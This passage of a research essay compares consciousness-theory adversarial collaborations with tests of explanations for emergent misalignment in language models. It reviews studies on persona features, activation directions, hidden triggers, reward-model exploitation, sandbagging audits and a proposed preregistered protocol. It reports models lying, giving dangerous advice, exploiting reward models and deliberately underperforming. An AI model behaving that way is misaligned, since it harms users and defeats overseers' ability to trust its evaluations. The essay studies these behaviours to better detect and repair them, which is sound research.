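Chis-Ciure accepts all of this. The Reach Principle requires only that some registered outcome would have counted, even slightly, against the claim being credited. It does not require anyone to abandon a core, and it allows the two outcomes to have very different weights. The researcher in the example meets the requirement because the null result lowered her confidence in A by three percentage points. Chis-Ciure also concedes that his principle would add nothing if both sides registered a complete probability model covering the core and every assumption. He thinks it is needed because no such model exists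 for theories of consciousness.

The reply answers the objection but makes the principle rather easy to satisfy. Proponents could register a very unlikely outcome as counting against their core, then count a routine success as support for it. Chis-Ciure notes that a tiny risk satisfies the condition as well as a large one, and leaves the strength of the evidence to other methods. The principle therefore limits which claim a success can support, but readers still need something like a Bayes factor to judge how strong that support is.

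### What to settle before the data arrive

| Tool | What researchers must supply in advance | What it leaves undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Lakatosian appraisal | A division of the theory into core and belt | How much one result counts, and when to give up |
| Bayesian adversarial collaboration | Probabilities for each outcome under each theory, and for each doubtful assumption | Where those probabilities come from |
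| Measure Centrality Index (2024) | A ranking of measurements by what their failure would change | What a success supports |
| Prediction maps | A network of the theory's claims and predictions | Which claim a result supports or undermines |
| Reach Principle | A table of what every outcome would count against, and what proponents would change | How strong the evidence is |

The Lakatosian approach requires the least before an experiment and is also the easiest to adjust afterwards to fit the result. Bayesian scoring requires the most beforehand. The Reach Principle falls between them because it requires a list of consequences but no probabilities.

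Getting proponents to commit may be the hardest part. Chis-Ciure suggests a procedure in which experts write down private judgements, discuss them, revise them privately and then combine them. He acknowledges that the evidence for its accuracy comes from questions whose answers could later be checked, which is not possible for the question of what a failed prediction should count against. He also wants outsiders to compare the commitments with the theory's published texts, in case proponents volunteer only assumptions they would not mind losing. If they refuse to risk anything more central to the theory, the registration at least makes that public.

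The Cogitate team could have counted the electrodes in V1 and V2 before analysing any synchrony, because scans show where surgeons have placed them. Both sides could then have registered how likely 12 electrodes were to reveal a lasting pattern, and IIT's proponents would have had to state any doubts about coverage before they knew whether the result went against their theory.

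## Rival explanations of why AI models behave as they do

Part of the dispute over IIT's synchrony prediction was whether 12 electrodes were enough to test it. People who study AI models have much better access, but they still disagree about why models behave as they do. If they have a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, they can record everything that happens inside it, change any part and run it again.

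A mechanistic explanation identifies the internal components and computations that cause a model's behaviour. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) also requires such explanations to be falsifiable by experiment.

Some safety claims depend on explanations of this kind. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) traces one type of misbehaviour to a pattern of internal activity and suggests that similar methods could become an "early warning system" during training. Such a system works only if the pattern causes the misbehaviour or reliably accompanies it, and it would miss misbehaviour that arises through another mechanism. A developer who claims to have removed a dangerous tendency makes the stronger assumption that no other mechanism can bring it back.

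### Bad code and broad misbehaviour

The pattern that OpenAI found concerns emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning that they trained it further on a small set of new examples. In each of the 6,000 examples, a user asked for help with code, and the assistant supplied code with a security hole without mentioning it. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the resulting model praised Nazis, lied about factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice, although the new examples contained nothing of the sort.

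To measure the effect, researchers ask a model open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A second model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, so gibberish doesn't count. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight questions and 6 per cent of the time on 48 preregistered ones. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley's team picked the eight afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour.

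Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on the same insecure code, but reworded the requests so that the user said they needed it for a security course. Most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared, so the code alone does not explain the effect. The apparent reason for writing it seems to matter too.

### Persona features

The best-known explanation is that the model learned to imitate many kinds of people while learning to predict internet text, and that fine-tuning on bad examples brings out the bad characters. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for these characters inside GPT-4o.

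As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites this list as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, in the hope that each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as sarcasm. Wang and colleagues used a dictionary of 2.1 million features and worked in four steps:

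1. They measured each feature's activity on 44 test questions, before and after fine-tuning on bad code or bad advice, and kept the 1,000 features that rose most.
2. They added each feature's pattern to the original model's activations, a technique called steering, and checked whether its answers became misaligned.
3. They subtracted the pattern from the misaligned models and checked whether their answers improved.
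4. They looked up the texts that activate the remaining features most strongly.

Ten features stood out. The strongest responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, so the team called it the "toxic persona". Several others involve sarcasm. In this account, a bad character would give bad advice, so strengthening that character helps the model match its training examples. That character would also behave badly in other situations, so the misbehaviour spreads.

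The change in the toxic persona feature's activity separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one, but the team had chosen the feature partly because its activity rose in misaligned models. Two other results are better evidence. The feature's activity rose when only 5 per cent of the training data was bad, even though the models still gave no misaligned answers at that level. It also rose in a version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on coding tests. That model scored zero on the main misalignment test but was more deceptive than its honest counterpart on other tests.

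In OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, Tom Dupré la Tour looked at the features that had weakened most in the misaligned models. Boosting one of them, which he calls the "assistant persona", brought misalignment below 1 per cent in all of these models. But suppressing features of this kind in the original model often caused little misbehaviour. He concludes that the toxic features drive misalignment while the assistant features protect against it.

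Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues repeated the analysis on four models whose weights are public in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026). Fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice produced misaligned answers 17 to 35 per cent of the time. Steering with a single "jailbreak persona" feature made Google's Gemma 3 give misaligned answers 62 per cent of the time, without any bad training data.

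The researchers also steered with features they picked at random from the 200 that had risen most. These had almost no effect, which suggests that a feature's meaning matters. But only about a fifth of the features they chose for their meaning caused misalignment, and how much a feature had risen did not predict how well it worked.

Their result that is hardest for the persona account to explain comes from fine-tuning on human writing. They searched a million web documents for those that most activated the harmful features and found stories about villains and domination. If fine-tuning causes misalignment by calling up characters that the model learned from such texts, fine-tuning on the texts themselves should cause it too. It did not do so reliably, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that another model had written from the same material did. The format or the machine-written phrasing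 must therefore contribute something that the persona account leaves out.

The account is also vague about what kind of character emerges. According to *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026), the general theory behind the account does not predict how coherent the new persona will be, or whether that persona can fully explain the model's behaviour. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, found that training a model on examples in a consistent character caused stronger misalignment than training it on advice that was merely wrong. They concede that their evidence about the model's internals is correlational.

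### A single direction

Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) found a simpler mechanism. They took the average activations of a misaligned model during its misaligned answers and subtracted the average during its aligned ones. The difference is a direction in activation space, which can be removed by setting the model's activity along it to zero.

Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that removing the direction at every layer cut misaligned answers from 17 per cent to 0.25 per cent. Removing it from two models with different fine-tuning eliminated 78 and 90 per cent of their misalignment. The directions from different fine-tunes were also nearly parallel.

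Soligo and colleagues caution that the success of a single direction does not rule out a more complicated structure, and Wang and colleagues found signs of such a structure. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it recommend crimes without making it less accurate, while steering it with a sarcasm feature did make it less accurate. None of their fine-tuned models had a pattern of misbehaviour that matched any single feature.

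Soligo's direction also comes from a model that was already misaligned, so it cannot show whether the structure existed beforehand. Nadaf, an independent researcher, looked for such a structure in an unmodified model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. He gave the model the same answer twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Because the answer was identical, any difference in activations came from the description of the speaker. He did this in four subjects, including code and medicine, and found a small set of directions, called a subspace, that all four largely shared. He then intervened on this subspace.

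| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the subspace from activations throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.7% with no removal, 27.5% after removing a random subspace |
| Stop fine-tuning from changing the weights along it | 26.6% | 26.7% with no restriction |
| Remove it only after fine-tuning | About a third fewer | No reduction with a random subspace |
| Add it to the untouched model | Up to 45.4% | None after adding a random vector |

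Nadaf uses these results to compare two accounts. In the inference account, the model infers from bad examples what sort of author it is supposed to be, and it applies that picture everywhere. In the accumulation account, fine-tuning changes whatever helps with the narrow task, and some of those changes happen to affect other behaviour. He thinks the results favour inference, because the subspace existed before training on the bad examples began.

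There is good evidence, at least in this one model, for a structure that existed before fine-tuning, but weaker evidence that the model infers something about the author of its training data. The first training step on insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers more strongly than the first step on the same code labelled educational, but the difference was only about 7 per cent of the push they shared. Ordinary chat data pushed in that direction more strongly than insecure code did. After 375 steps, the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, against 4.5 to 8.0 per cent for the educational versions, so the contrast that Betley and colleagues reported had disappeared or even reversed.

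Nadaf acknowledges a problem with the most striking result in the table, 0.0 per cent. With the subspace removed, the model also failed to learn the narrow bad behaviour in its training examples. Removing the subspace may have eliminated a specific source of misalignment, or it may have stopped the model from portraying any bad character at all. Nadaf had a test that could distinguish between these explanations but did not run it on this model.

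### Accounts without a persona

Schreiber and Goldstein think emergent misalignment results from training for too long. They fine-tuned one version of each of 12 public models on secure code and another on insecure code, then compared the two versions' completions of 240 sentences. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both training runs. The researchers also saved copies of the models during training and looked for the last one that was not significantly more misaligned than its secure counterpart. On average, these copies had learned 93 per cent of the coding task. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model, this copy came from step 8 of 40 in both runs.

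The finding about size seems to conflict with the results of Vetter and colleagues, who found misalignment in all four of their models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. The training data probably explain much of the difference. Schreiber and Goldstein cite an earlier study in which the same 32-billion-parameter model was misaligned about 42 per cent of the time after training on bad medical advice and never after training on insecure code.

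Overtraining explains when misalignment appears but not what changes inside the model, so it is compatible with the persona account. The two accounts lead to different practical advice, though. Someone who accepts the overtraining account would stop training early and consider the model safe, while someone who accepts the persona account would worry that the toxic feature had already risen, as it did in Wang's models before they gave any misaligned answers. A copy of a model that is "not significantly worse" may also be slightly worse in a way that 720 sampled answers cannot reveal.

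Other accounts dispense with personas or reverse their role. Nadaf describes two of them:

- Minegishi and colleagues (2026) start from the idea that a network packs more features into its activations than it has room for, so some of them overlap. Training that strengthens one feature then spills over into its neighbours, some of which are harmful.
- Wyse and colleagues (2025) argue that the fine-tuned model follows instructions more readily and is quicker to perceive hostile intent in a question.

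*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that emergent misalignment comes from damage to a model's ability to keep different characters apart, not from a shift towards a bad one. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would fine-tune a model on harmful data while also training it to keep answering questionnaires as the original model did when playing various characters. If the assistant still turned bad, a shift towards a bad character could happen without any collapse.

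Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, doubt that the measurements are stable enough to support any of these accounts. They could misalign models, and at first a few good examples seemed to repair the models almost immediately and make them resist further attempts to misalign them. But the good answers differed in length from the bad ones, and when Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, they could misalign the models again. Their result casts more doubt on studies of repair than on whether the original effect is real.

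### Many cures for one problem

Researchers have reduced emergent misalignment by intervening on quite different parts of a model. The last row of the table comes from *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), a study of a Llama model that had learned to give risky financial advice.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers before | After |
|---|---|---|
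| Remove a single direction at every layer (Soligo and colleagues) | 17% | 0.25% |
| Subtract a feature linked to megalomaniac declarations (Vetter and colleagues) | 17–28% | About 1% |
| Remove a subspace throughout fine-tuning (Nadaf) | 27.7% | 0.0% |
| Steer towards honesty (*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*) | 40.7% | 20.8–24.2% |

These effect sizes are not comparable because the studies used different models, questions and graders. But all the interventions helped, so an improvement after any one of them is weak evidence that its target was the cause. In the Llama study, the honesty direction came from the model before the bad training, which seems to have left it intact. Pushing the model along that direction still halved the misalignment, so an intervention can apparently reduce misalignment without targeting its cause.

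Steering a model into misalignment also gives ambiguous evidence. It shows that the model contains a route to misbehaviour, but not that fine-tuning used that route. Vetter and colleagues found that the features best at causing misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 often failed to remove it, as would happen if fine-tuning had used a different route.

Small differences between interventions can reverse the result. Nadaf reports a 2026 study by Drake and Eberstadt, who removed a persona direction during training and saw misalignment fall. When they instead steered the model away from the persona, misalignment rose from about 24 to 51 per cent. They suggest that training overcompensated for the steering. Both interventions act against the same persona, so a developer who knew only that it was involved could easily have picked the harmful one.

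### Misbehaviour on cue

Wang and colleagues found that about 120 examples of secure code were enough to re-align a misaligned model, and that mixing enough good data with the bad kept models aligned. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues tested both remedies with questions that resembled the bad training data. In one experiment, they trained models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They asked the models the usual questions, then repeated them with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, so that it resembled code.

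| Condition | GPT-4o misaligned | GPT-4.1 misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions, up to 90% insecure code | Under 0.4% | Under 2.1% |
| Python formatting, 20% insecure code | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| Python formatting, 90% insecure code | 25.0% | 43.3% |

The cue can be unrelated to code. In another experiment, 20 per cent of the training data were fish recipes with poisonous ingredients, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model answered ordinary questions well. When someone said they were bored on a fishing trip, rather than a road trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned.

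Further training on 10,000 helpful conversations did not fully repair models that had learned from insecure code, which still misbehaved when prompts contained code-related cues. Wang and colleagues had suggested that retraining on data from an unrelated subject mainly suppresses the misalignment. Even the educational version of the insecure code, which seemed harmless in 2025, made GPT-4.1 misbehave when questions resembled the training requests.

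These results count against the simplest persona account, in which fine-tuning replaces the assistant with a worse one everywhere. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models also learn "conditional personas" that appear in particular contexts. An early warning system that monitors the toxic feature on ordinary questions might therefore miss them. Dubiński and colleagues also tested inoculation prompting, which involves telling the model during training that the bad behaviour is acceptable in that setting. This prevented misalignment on ordinary questions, but instructions similar to those used in training could still trigger some. The problem may also affect commercial models, because Anthropic has used a related remedy in training.

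### A global workspace in a language model

In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic argued in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that the company's model, Claude, contains something that functions like the workspace in GNWT, one of the theories that Cogitate tested. Their claim is about how the model organises information, which is a separate question from whether it has experiences. *J-Space*, an explainer that reproduces a small version of the method, concludes that the results do not show whether Claude has experiences.

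Their tool is called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (Bownds, 2026) explains that the lens measures how a model's internal activations affect its eventual outputs, averaged over many contexts. Suppose that strengthening an activation pattern makes the word "spider" more likely later on, by 0.5 units in one text and 0.3 in another, but less likely by 0.2 in a third. The average effect is 0.2, so the lens would link the pattern to "spider" even in a text where the word never appears.

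The patterns that the lens identifies make up what Gurnee and colleagues call the J-space, which lies in a band of the model's middle layers. They report that the J-space has five properties they would expect of a workspace. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares it to the small part of our brain activity that we can describe, control and use for deliberate reasoning.

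Anthropic published comments from outside experts alongside the paper, including *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* by Dehaene and Naccache (2026). Naccache helped Dehaene develop GNWT. They discussed the work with Jack Lindsey, one of the paper's authors, in May and June, while the Anthropic team was still revising it, partly in response to their questions. This resembles the early stage of an adversarial collaboration, but Dehaene and Naccache are proponents of the theory that inspired the paper. They are well placed to judge how closely the findings match that theory, but they are not the obvious people to argue for a rival explanation.

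The lens selects patterns by their effect on the model's words, so it is unsurprising that the model can report what those patterns represent. The J-space could instead hold words the model is about to produce, with no special role in reasoning. Evidence for a workspace would have to come from properties that the lens does not guarantee. For instance, researchers could swap one pattern for another and check whether the answer to a multi-step problem changes accordingly, even though the swapped concept never appears in the text. IIT's proponents would object to inferring consciousness from such results.

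### Two explanations of one network

Even with complete access to a network, researchers may be unable to settle on one explanation of its behaviour. Méloux and colleagues showed this with small trained networks in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025). They tried two strategies. One starts with a candidate algorithm and looks for it in the network. The other starts with a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour and works out what that part computes. Both strategies produced many answers, including many different parts that reproduced the behaviour perfectly and several valid interpretations of each part.

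An invented network shows how this can happen. It has two inputs, A and B, and should answer "yes" when exactly one of them is on. Part 1 counts the inputs that are on and subtracts 2 if both are. Part 2 adds 1 if only A is on and 1 if only B is on. The network answers "yes" if the two parts' results add up to more than 0.5.

| A | B | Part 1 | Part 2 | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
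| On | Off | 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Off | On | 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| On | On | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

Suppose Part 1 of a network counts, Part 2 checks for each input separately, and either part alone can produce every right answer. A researcher who switches off Part 2 could conclude that the network works by counting, while one who switches off Part 1 could conclude that it checks for each input separately. Both explanations pass the same causal test. If the behaviour were dangerous, a developer who deleted only Part 1 would remove a real cause without changing what the network does.

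A researcher could find both parts in this tiny network and give the full explanation, but nobody can search every part of a model with billions of weights. Kleiner and Hoel describe a different problem for consciousness, in which two systems behave identically but differ inside. Here there is one system, and researchers know everything inside it.

A method may also find explanations where there is nothing to explain. In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on normally trained language models and on models with random weights, which had learned nothing. They then used an automated procedure to describe each feature and score the description. The scores were similar for both kinds of model. A feature with a convincing label is therefore not necessarily one that the model learned or uses. Steering experiments like those of Wang and colleagues are much better evidence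 than the labels.

Random comparisons also help show how much of a result is real. Nadaf found that three separately misaligned models had changed in nearly the same direction, with a similarity score of 0.90. Based on geometry, unrelated changes should score about 0.014, but when he made random changes of a matching kind and ran them through the same analysis, they scored 0.11. The misaligned models still scored far higher, but a result of 0.15 would have looked impressive against the 0.014 baseline despite being only slightly above the score for random changes.

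### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can also check a method on a case they built to have a known answer. Nadaf did this for one prediction of the inference account. In its strongest form, the account implies that the model can move towards a bad character with almost no increase in its original training loss, which would explain why misalignment spreads so easily. The loss would then rise more slowly at first than the square of the distance moved. Nadaf planted an artificial direction in which the loss rose with the fourth power of the distance, and his method measured an exponent of 4.00. For the real directions, it measured 2.00, the ordinary value. Because the method had detected the planted case, this null result counts against the strongest form of the account.

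Other researchers build whole mechanisms into networks. Tracr, which David Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, translates a short program into the weights of a small language-model-style network, so anyone can check a proposed explanation of the network against the program. These networks are much tidier than trained ones. In 2024, Rohan Gupta and colleagues released InterpBench, a set of networks trained to use known mechanisms, whose weights look more like those of ordinary trained networks. A method that fails on these networks is unlikely to work on a commercial model, but success on them does not show that it would.

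Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a larger test in 2025, in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. AI companies often train a model with a reward model, a second system that scores its answers. Marks and colleagues taught a model about supposed flaws in reward models and then trained it to exploit some of them. It also exploited others it had only read about, which suggests it had acquired the general aim of getting high scores from the reward model.

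Four teams, who did not know how the researchers had trained the model, then looked for worrying behaviour and its cause. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the hidden objective, but the fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not. Wang and colleagues note that some of the teams used sparse autoencoders to identify the behaviour and trace it to the training data.

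The test is better than most evidence about explanations because everyone would have known if a team was wrong. But it does not show that internal analysis made the difference, since the successful teams could also search the training data and the unsuccessful one could not. Four teams and one model are also too few to estimate how often an audit would succeed.

Investigators were less successful in a later exercise. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team fine-tuned several models, some of which deliberately underperformed under certain conditions, and another team tried to identify them but could not do so reliably. Training the models on a correct demonstration of the task recovered the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved the other models too, so improvement did not prove that a model had deliberately underperformed.

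By comparison, finding the persona features was fairly easy, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. They already knew which misbehaviour they were looking for and had questions that reliably produced it. They could also compare the model before and after a brief period of narrow training that changed little else. An auditor examining a new model for an unknown problem would have none of these advantages.

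## How a joint preregistered test of AI explanations could work

The same advantages make emergent misalignment a good first subject for a joint test. AI researchers have already used most parts of such a test, but separately.

### What AI researchers have tried

In 2021, van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer noted in *Preregistering NLP Research* that natural language processing researchers rarely discussed preregistration, and proposed questions that a plan should answer. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, held workshops on preregistration in 2020 and 2021, but *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) points out that these used a more demanding version, in which reviewers accept a paper before anyone runs the experiments. Ordinary preregistration only needs a third party to date the plan. According to *Reproducibility* (2025), AI research venues do not require preregistration.

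Developers' safety reports could use it too. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological dangers, asks developers to state which results would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also state whether they registered this beforehand, publicly or with a credible third party.

The best-documented adversarial collaboration on AI was about forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 22 people who disagreed about the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 reading, debating and forecasting. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters (people with very accurate forecasting records) and two domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were all domain experts.

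| Median forecast of catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Many participants did not attribute even these small changes to the arguments they had heard. Misunderstanding was probably not the main obstacle, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring the two groups closer. They expected one of the best questions to close only about 5 per cent of the gap, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. *Risk Analysis* published the study in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*.

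The poor convergence is only a limited warning, because researchers can check a claim about a model's internals within one project, without having to wait until 2100 as with the forecasts. But it does show that effort and mutual understanding are not enough to produce agreement without a result that both sides expect to be decisive.

In June and early July 2025, the rival companies OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their in-house safety tests on each other's public models (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*). Each company relaxed some of its safety filters to let the tests run, and they exchanged results before publishing. Anthropic's testers found that OpenAI's o3 was at least as well aligned as their own models overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude Opus 4 to help simulated users do harm.

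The testers used the interface available to outside developers and could not see the models' private reasoning text. They aimed for broad impressions rather than precise comparisons. The exercise shows that competitors will cooperate on testing, but it compared how models behave and did not test rival explanations of that behaviour.

### Preregistered studies of model internals

Several studies of model internals in 2026 fixed their criteria in advance. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) examines internal patterns that make a model carry out a task. Before running any model, the researchers committed to a range of scores for each of 12 tasks. The average score across six models was above the range on all 12, including two negative controls. Without the recorded ranges, readers might have taken the high scores as evidence that the researchers understood the patterns.

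*Before the Choice* (2026) required a classifier trained on a model's internals to beat four baselines. It clearly beat only one, so the researchers declared their main hypothesis unmet and did not test whether the internal patterns caused anything. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026), accuracy on one set of problems rose by 6.4 points, short of the registered threshold of 8.25, and the paper classed the result as "unclear". It classed another test as "unscorable" because a sanity check did no better than always guessing the most common answer. A joint test needs both labels, since an ambiguous result and a failed measurement call for different responses.

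Outsiders cannot always verify the date of a preregistration. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), a study of networks of language models, describes its registered predictions as time-stamped files in the project's own repository. Nadaf likewise fixed his persona subspace by writing it to disk. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) instead has a study registered on the Open Science Framework, which Cogitate also used. An independent record matters more when rivals are involved, because neither side should have to trust the other's files.

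A brief search found no study in which rival teams jointly tested an explanation of a model's internals. The nearest match, *Automated Adversarial Collaboration for Advancing Theory Building in the Cognitive Sciences* (Chandramouli, Kachergis and Jagadish, 2026), used language models as advocates for three theories of how people sort things into categories. The system proposed models and experiments, and usually identified the theory that had generated the simulated data, though less reliably when the data were very noisy. No human proponent had to accept the result, which is the hardest part of a real collaboration.

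### Brains and models as objects of a joint test

| | Human brains | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Access to internals | Scattered electrodes, or blurred signals from outside the head | Every activation, for anyone who has the weights |
| Cost of repetition | Recruiting and recording more people | Computing time, on identical copies |
| Causal intervention | Rare, for instance with magnetic pulses | Routine: change any part and run the model again |
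| Held-out samples | Every new volunteer is a new case | New answers are plentiful, but new kinds of model are scarce |
| Neutral analysts | Cogitate assembled a consortium | Easy for public models, but companies control access to their own |
| Replacement | None during a research project | New models every few months |

Models are much easier to study in the first three respects. Cogitate could not add electrodes to V1 and V2 after its synchrony test, but a team that doubts a measurement of a public model can repeat it at any layer.

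Held-out samples are a subtler problem. A team can generate a million new answers, but they all come from one model, and fine-tuned versions of that model are not independent either. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six public models on bad data, four of them from the Qwen family. A pattern found in all six might be specific to Qwen, with the other two models matching by chance.

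Models also go out of date. By the time the two companies published their cross-evaluation in August 2025, OpenAI (2025) had launched GPT-5, which the testers had not had access to. If a test of a commercial model took as long as Cogitate, the company would have replaced the model long before the test ended.

### Two accounts of emergent misalignment

The following protocol shows what a joint test might look like. *All its numbers are illustrative, except those attributed to published studies.*

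According to account A, one direction in a model's activations causes most of the broad misbehaviour that follows narrow harmful training. According to account B, the direction only accompanies the misbehaviour, so suppressing it would not stop the misbehaviour.

Anna Soligo's team, which found a direction that different misaligned models share, comes closest to A. Li and colleagues, who are among the main critics of that view, found that a fine-tuned model misbehaves more on questions that lie closer, in the original model's activations, to its harmful training data. The average correlation between distance and misbehaviour was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. But they also found that removing a model's own direction reduces its misbehaviour, so they would probably not defend B in this strict form.

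Each account has a team of proponents, and the teams agree on the plan and register it with an outside repository. A neutral team then trains the models, runs the frozen code and scores the answers. The proponents see no results until the scoring is complete.

### Models, removal and controls

The proponents develop their method on Qwen2.5, the model family used in much of the published evidence. The neutral team tests it on four models from other developers, such as versions of Gemma, Olmo, Llama and Mistral. The team fine-tunes each model three times on a set of harmful advice that neither side has seen. A model qualifies only if at least 10 per cent of its answers are then misaligned, because otherwise there is too little misbehaviour to remove. If a model does not qualify, the team replaces it with the next one on a registered reserve list.

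The neutral team finds each model's direction the way Soligo's team did, by comparing average activations on misaligned and aligned answers. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) warns that such a direction may also reflect differences in content or style, so the team matches the answers for length. It uses 100 questions to find the directions and keeps another 400 for the test.

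Removing the direction means subtracting whatever part of the activations lies along it. If *h* is the list of activations and *v* is the direction, scaled to length 1, the new activations are:

h′ = h − (h · v) v

For example, if *h* is (3, 4) and *v* is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). The neutral team makes this change while the model answers, at layers the proponents chose using Qwen2.5.

Removing any direction might disrupt a model enough to change its behaviour, so the team also removes 20 control directions, one at a time. Each control must carry about as much of the model's activity as the real direction, because a typical random direction carries very little, and removing it would disrupt the model too little for a fair comparison. Nadaf used a random subspace of the same size as his persona subspace but, as he acknowledges, did not match how much activity it carried.

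A separate model then scores every answer without knowing which condition produced it. The result is the share of misbehaviour that disappears with the real direction, compared with the controls:

share removed = (rate after control removal − rate after real removal) / rate after control removal

If 23 per cent of answers are misaligned after the control removals and 5 per cent after the real one, the share of misalignment removed is 18/23, or 78 per cent.

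Nadaf's estimate for removal after training was 36 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 17 to 52, based on 83 questions. The interval shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of questions, so 400 questions should narrow it to about eight points either side. The full test would cover 12 fine-tuned models, each under 22 conditions (20 controls, the real removal and no removal). With five answers per question, each condition needs 2,000 answers, which makes 528,000 in total. Another group could rerun the whole test from the same files.

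### Thresholds and safety claims

A's proponents predict that the whole interval will lie above 60 per cent, and B's proponents predict that it will lie below 25 per cent. B's proponents allow for some reduction because the direction may overlap with a real cause. An account wins if its prediction holds in at least three of the four models and the rival prediction holds in none.

Before anyone compares these figures, the intervention must pass three checks.

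1. Activity along the direction falls by at least 95 per cent at the chosen layers and stays low in later ones. Networks can rebuild what researchers delete. When Nadaf edited a model's weights to remove his subspace, about 97 per cent of the structure re-formed inside the space he had cleared.
2. The model still works. The share of coherent answers and its score on a general test of ability each fall by no more than three points.
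3. The method gives the right verdict on two models with known answers. The neutral team builds one model in which a planted direction drives the misbehaviour, and another in which a planted direction lights up during misbehaviour but has no effect on the answers.

If a check fails, the test cannot be scored and counts against neither account. *Alignment Backfire* (2026), a study of instructions meant to make groups of AI agents safer, shows why the checks matter. Its registered predictions failed even though the check on the intervention succeeded, so the researchers could not blame the failure on an instruction that had no effect.

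| Outcome | Share removed | Safety claim it supports | Safety claim it undermines |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | Above 60% | Deleting the direction removes most of this misbehaviour in models like these | The direction is only a symptom |
| B wins | Below 25% | None about repair | Deleting the direction repairs the model |
| Inconclusive | In between, or the models disagree | None, unless the intervals are narrow enough to show a partial effect | Deleting the direction is enough by itself, if most intervals stay below 60% |
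| Unscorable | Not calculated | None | None |

A win for A would not show that a repaired model is safe. In the example above, one answer in 20 is still misaligned. The hidden triggers that Dubiński and colleagues found suggest that a repair could also still fail in certain contexts, so 100 of the 400 questions should resemble the harmful training data. The team would report results on these questions separately, and a developer could claim a general repair only if the model also met the threshold on them.

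If B wins, the direction could still be useful as an alarm, since it might signal misbehaviour without causing it. To find out, the team would also have to register a measure of how often a model misbehaves without any rise in the direction. Developers need that number if they use the direction only for monitoring, and the causal result if they delete it as a repair.

The proponents also register what they will change after each outcome. Under Chis-Ciure's Reach Principle, a success supports only claims that a failure would have counted against. If A's proponents reserve the right to blame a failure on the choice of layers, a success does not support the claim that the direction causes the misbehaviour.

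### Both accounts may be partly true

Published results already suggest that the truth lies in between. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports figures for a Qwen2.5 model trained on bad medical advice. The table puts these and two results from other teams on the protocol's scale, ignoring the width of the intervals.

| Removal after training | Share removed | Verdict on the illustrative thresholds |
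|---|---|---|
| Soligo and colleagues, every layer | About 99%, if a control would have had no effect | A |
| Drake and Eberstadt, one band of layers | About 55% | Inconclusive |
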